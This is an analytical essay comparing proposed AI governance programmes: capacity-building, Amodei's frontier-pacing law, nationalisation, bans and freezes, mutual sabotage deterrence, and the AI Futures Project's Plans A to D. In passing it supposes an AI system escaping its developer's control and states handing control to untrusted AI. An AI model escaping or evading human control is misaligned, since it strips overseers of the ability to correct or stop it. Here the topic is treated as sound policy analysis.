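Winter and Bullock call their programme *radical optionality*. It rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that *transformative AI*, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm will follow, or how best to manage them.
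3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

Each assumption rules out a rival programme. If the first were false, most of the spending would be unnecessary. If the second were false, officials could predict what AI will do and write the right rules today. Thierer would dispute the third. If the fourth were false, the government could wait and see. Winter and Bullock do not try to prove the first assumption. The fourth has the most direct support, including the years the Pentagon has taken to set up its own AI offices.

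Many of Winter and Bullock's measures are about information. They would protect any AI company employee who tells a designated federal agency about a serious danger, even when the company has broken no law. California's SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose job involves assessing or managing catastrophic risks. American railway workers already have similar protection when they report hazardous conditions. Winter and Bullock would also write CAISI, the government's testing body, into statute and let developers share safety information without fear of antitrust suits. To stop foreign governments from stealing models, they want detailed security standards that companies must meet to win federal contracts.

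CNAS proposes much the same preparation under three headings: knowing what AI can do, changing policy quickly, and responding to incidents. It also proposes that the White House science office and CAISI draft a plan now for compulsory testing and information-sharing, in case the voluntary arrangements fail. CNAS expects those arrangements to weaken as openness becomes more expensive for companies.

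Frelinger and Mueller start from the fear of an all-out race between countries that each believe the first to build AGI will permanently dominate the others. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy borrows from the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, and aims neither to win the race nor to restrict progress. The strategy is weaker if the main danger is a system that nobody can control. Better defences against a rival's weapons may not help much then, although Frelinger and Mueller could answer that a country that feels less threatened has less reason to rush to build such a system.

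#### Is a 5% chance enough?

Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost unlimited money on preparation. They write that even a 5% chance of some benefit from a measure would justify its cost a thousand times over.

Suppose a testing programme costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of working. It breaks even if success is worth $2 billion. If a good transition to transformative AI is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one (roughly a year of the world's output), success has to raise the probability of a good transition by only 0.002 percentage points, which is a very low bar. For the programme to be worth a thousand times its cost, success would have to raise that probability by 2 points. That is a lot to ask of one programme, and showing that it would have some benefit is not enough to support the claim.

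The sum also assumes that the programme can't do harm. If it also had a 5% chance of worsening the odds by the same amount, the expected benefit would be zero and the government would have lost its $100 million. Winter and Bullock tell governments to avoid counterproductive measures, but it can be hard to know in advance which measures those are. They make a similar point against the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should restrict activities not yet shown to be safe. Some of its supporters say that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so restricting it could lead to catastrophe too. Their answer also applies to a programme justified by a small chance of an enormous benefit, since it might have a small chance of doing enormous harm.

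The argument also can't be used to rank programmes, because nearly every programme passes its test when the stakes are this high. Expert staff, legislative time and political capital are scarce, as well as money. An expert who joins CAISI can't also work for the Pentagon, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Winter and Bullock would spend political capital, like money, almost without limit, but a senator who uses it on whistleblower protection has less left for audits.

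Fist, Khan and colleagues set a stricter test in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation. A measure must cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates its own research, must not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, and must not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. It must also interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI and target only work that could cause serious, irreversible harm. Twenty-three measures still passed, so the case for preparation doesn't depend on the 5% claim.

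#### Are these measures the most realistic?

Winter and Bullock also claim that capacity-building is more politically realistic than stricter rules. This is plausible if the stricter rules are a treaty or a national ban, but less so for more modest rules. Three states have already passed transparency laws, and Wiblin thinks that some measures popular in both parties, perhaps including compulsory protection for model weights, might win 70 or more Senate votes.

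The federal record is weaker. Companies, campaigners and the White House all say they want better testing, yet Winter and Bullock admit that Congress has treated the main bill to set up an evaluation programme as a messaging bill, which lets its sponsors take a position with little hope of passing it. In the summer of 2026, a House committee advanced several AI bills without the extra money for CAISI. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times CAISI's funding.

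Wide agreement may make a larger testing office harder to fund, because a proposal that nobody opposes often has no strong supporters either. Companies gain little from such an office, and few voters have heard of one. How drastic a measure is also tends to be a poor guide to how hard it is to take, at least when a president can act alone. The June 2026 export controls needed no new law, while the milder step of hiring testers still lacked funds.

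#### Premature use, legitimacy and abuse

A government with more capacity may be too eager to use it. Winter and Bullock accept the risk but think that keeping regulators weak is a bad way to prevent overregulation. They would rely on oversight by elected officials, and point out that a testing laboratory or a reporting rule is harder to abuse than a power to shut companies down. Letting an agency rewrite rules quickly may also weaken democratic control, because the public has less time to object. Winter and Bullock reply that an unprepared government is more likely to act undemocratically in a crisis, such as by suddenly taking over the industry.

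The hardest objection for Winter and Bullock is that a president could use AI powers to punish opponents or stay in office. They think the administration abused its powers in its dispute with Anthropic, but they also note that in a real emergency a government might need to take the same steps, such as cutting a company out of military supply chains or forcing it to change a model. They therefore suggest requiring governments to use AI systems that refuse illegal orders, rather than widening emergency powers.

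Because of this restraint, a government that had followed Winter and Bullock's advice might understand a danger but have no clear power to stop it. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, someone would have to act within hours, and officials would probably stretch an older law, as they did in June. Giving the government the missing power would bring back the risk of abuse.

Another objection is that private bodies could do most of the regulating. Winter and Bullock like the idea of licensed private regulators, who can move faster than a ministry. But someone has to license these regulators and remove the incompetent ones, and an industry group can't force a reckless company to follow its standards.

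### Changing who controls AI

#### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with principles for a law. In Part 2, Amodei starts from the premise that the danger depends on how people build and govern AI. He rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop the technology first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely.

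Amodei's plan would require a risk assessment whenever a company began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Officials would gain a new power to block a model's training and internal use, as well as its release, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's condition that officials follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

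The plan would slow development by requiring a wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model may help improve its successors. This would allow at most four to six rounds of such improvement a year, however fast training became. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would allow 26 rounds. A wait does not limit how much better each model can be, so Amodei would also let regulators block a model that passes a set level of ability without matching safeguards, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains.

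Amodei responds to Trump's argument about China by proposing to slow both countries down. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass the three chip bills now attached to the defence act. He also wants to stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power or copying American models. The United States would keep its lead if these controls delayed China at least as much as the safety rules delayed American companies, but nobody has shown that they would.

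The plan would need the approval of Congress and the president, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought that Republicans might now be willing to work with Democrats. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was received coldly outside Anthropic, though several of the harshest critics liked much of it and wanted it to go further.

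The most serious criticism is that nobody knows how to tell which models are safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project made this argument the day the plan came out. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they warn that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law but reveal little. He also thinks the companies that promised evaluators employee-level access have not fully delivered it, because they have trade secrets to protect.

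The law could partly meet this objection by putting the burden of proof on the developer. If a company had to prove that its safeguards matched its model's abilities, uncertainty would be a reason to delay the model's release rather than allow it. Officials would still have to judge the proof, so this would work only as well as the best available tests.

Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, doubts Anthropic's sincerity more than he doubts the plan. He calls the essay very good but notes that the one federal bill Anthropic has promoted, its October draft, would let the government block a model only if catastrophe were imminent. Amodei says a law based on his principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this by writing the strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

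#### A government-run project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the US government to take over the development of transformative AI. In his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, as Winter and Bullock summarise them, he argues that national security will force the United States to stop private companies from working on it and to spend trillions of dollars on an equivalent of the Manhattan Project, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. He thinks private laboratories have little chance of protecting their models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, so a private race could end with China holding the same systems.

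Congress would have to provide the money and almost certainly the legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The leading AI companies are worth far more than the mills were, and their owners would expect compensation.

The usual objection is that the project would give one president control of the most powerful technology. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest essay for the AI Futures Project, adds that a national race has no good ending. The United States might try to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems it does not fully trust in order to win faster. China might attack before either happened. The two countries could still make a deal later, but years of secret chip production would make it harder to verify. Aschenbrenner's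 supporters can reply that elected leaders, unlike company executives, answer to voters, and that a race is already under way. This is a fair argument against leaving matters to the companies, but it doesn't address how the race would end.

#### A ban or a freeze

The premise of the Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence is that people can't control a system more capable than they are, so slower progress would only delay the disaster. Sanders compares the situation to a car racing towards a cliff, where the driver should brake rather than ease off the accelerator.

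A general freeze would be simpler and broader, stopping companies from training any model beyond the present frontier, whether or not anyone thought it superintelligent. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause such training for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including prominent researchers, but the big laboratories carried on. A freeze therefore needs legal force. Congress and the president would have to give officials the power to inspect data centres and punish companies that trained in secret.

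Both proposals could bind American companies without any foreign government's consent, but they would not stop development elsewhere. Amodei raises this objection, as do Winter and Bullock. Supporters reply that a country gains nothing by being first to build a machine it can't control, so China has the same reason to stop. This reply is persuasive only if Chinese leaders share the premise. A formal treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, though presidents often make international agreements by other means.

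The two proposals also fail in different ways. Under the ban, lawyers could argue for years about whether a system matched human ability across "a broad range" of tasks. A freeze based on computing power would be easier to apply, but it would block some harmless models and miss dangerous ones that developers had learned to train with less computing power.

#### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that no major power will let a rival gain overwhelming superiority through AI. A country that tried should expect others to sabotage it, first with spying and covert cyberattacks on its training runs, and in the worst case by bombing its data centres. They call this stand-off *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured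 destruction. They also propose investment in American chips and controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

This scheme needs less legislation than the others because a president can already order covert operations, subject to reporting to Congress. It also needs no treaty. But deterrence requires rivals to know what would provoke an attack and to believe it would happen. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spell out the steps of escalation and build data centres far from cities.

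Nuclear deterrence had clearer signals. Satellites can detect a missile silo but not a better training method, so a country might not know that its rival had pulled ahead until it was too late. It might also attack over a false alarm. Marsh thinks sabotage gains much less time than an agreement would, and that it could plausibly lead to a world war. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that states can already sabotage each other's projects, so open rules would reduce an existing danger. That argument holds if the rules restrain attacks, but not if they make governments more comfortable with ordering them.

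| Proposal | New authority | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | To block training, internal use and release | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber |
| Government-run project | To take over frontier development and fund it | Congress and the president |
| Ban on superintelligence | To outlaw a class of systems and create a new agency | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber; other countries, to stop it worldwide |
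| Freeze on frontier development | To halt training above a limit and inspect data centres | As for the ban |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Little in law | The president; rivals must believe the threat |

### How political will changes a programme

The AI Futures Project does not have a single recommendation for all circumstances. Marsh sets out four plans that differ mainly in how much the government and the leading companies care about the danger:

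| Plan | Government | Leading companies | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Committed, with a strong international agreement | Work under the agreement | The United States and China slow down together and check on each other |
| B | Committed, but with no strong agreement | Willing ones coordinate with the government | The United States builds a lead of a year or more, then spends it on safety research |
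| C | Little involved | Somewhat concerned | Companies race, and a leader uses some of its advantage for safety |
| D | Very little oversight | The leader is unconcerned, though a few employees work on safety | Companies race to superintelligence |

Marsh considers Plan A by far the best but also the least likely, and C or D the most likely. Marsh's proposals for the period before the will for Plan A exists look a lot like capacity-building. Congress would create a small joint committee on AGI. Officials would start a register of advanced chips, and engineers would develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but prevents it from training new ones.

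That equipment would also give AI companies less reason to oppose an agreement. They would fight hard against one that could be enforced only by switching data centres off, because they would lose most of their income. They would have less to lose if the equipment let them keep selling access to existing models. A programme can therefore make itself more politically feasible, which a forecast based on today's votes would miss.

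In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its full recommendation, *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop training new models but keep using existing ones, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. Development then resumes under a shared capability ceiling, set at about the level of the best human experts by 2035, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might agree because it shares some of the same fears and, since it is behind, an enforced tie would suit it.

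The two governments would not need to trust each other. They would jointly control the few factories that make advanced chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. In a country with ten million chips, that would leave 150,000 unaccounted for. The project's researchers calculate that a secret programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from its hidden chips. They do not want an indefinite freeze, partly for this reason and partly because arms-control agreements tend to collapse and better methods will eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary university hardware.

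Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. A reader who commented on the project's announcement argued that by 2028 a frightened public might prefer a simpler promise, that the government will take over the AI companies. The reader objected that the scenario does not explain why no candidate makes that promise.

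The project replies that Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander adds Milton Friedman's argument that real change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plan ready, which is close to Kingdon's account of policy windows. These arguments support publishing the plan more than they show that a government could follow it for 11 years, through at least two presidential elections and any dispute over Taiwan.

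The plans also show that the same measure can be good or bad depending on what follows. Wiblin thinks tighter chip controls would strengthen the American position in talks with China. Marsh is unsure. China would have more reason to want a deal if it expected to lose the race, but the United States would have less reason to want one if it expected to win.

### Where the programmes disagree

Kapoor and colleagues, like Amodei, expect models to keep improving quickly. They disagree with him about what happens next, especially about whether AI will soon do open-ended research well enough to speed up its own development. If it does, a slow-moving society could have months to adapt instead of years. Tests of how well AI does research bear directly on this dispute, but better results on problems with easily checked answers may not settle it.

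Thierer agrees with Winter and Bullock that officials predict technology badly. Thierer concludes that officials should do less, while Winter and Bullock want them to be better informed before they do more. The transformative programmes require different kinds of competence from government. Amodei's regulators must judge individual models. A freeze needs inspectors who can count chips, which is easier, and a government-run project needs leaders whom the public can trust with enormous power. Someone who thinks officials are honest but technically weak might prefer a freeze to Amodei's plan, even though the freeze is more drastic. Someone who thinks officials are technically able but dishonest might prefer Amodei's plan, with its outside evaluators and formal procedures, to anything that puts the state in charge.

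Political objections are harder to separate from objections on the merits. One way to do it is to ask what each person or group would want if every major country were willing to sign an agreement. Winter and Bullock would still oppose a ban, since they think the policy itself is bad. The AI Futures Project would move straight to Plan A, so its obstacle is politics. Amodei has given both political and substantive reasons against a pause, and Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite one that included China. If Amodei said yes, his dispute with Sanders and Casar would be mostly about diplomacy; if he said no, it would be about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely, which China's agreement would not resolve.
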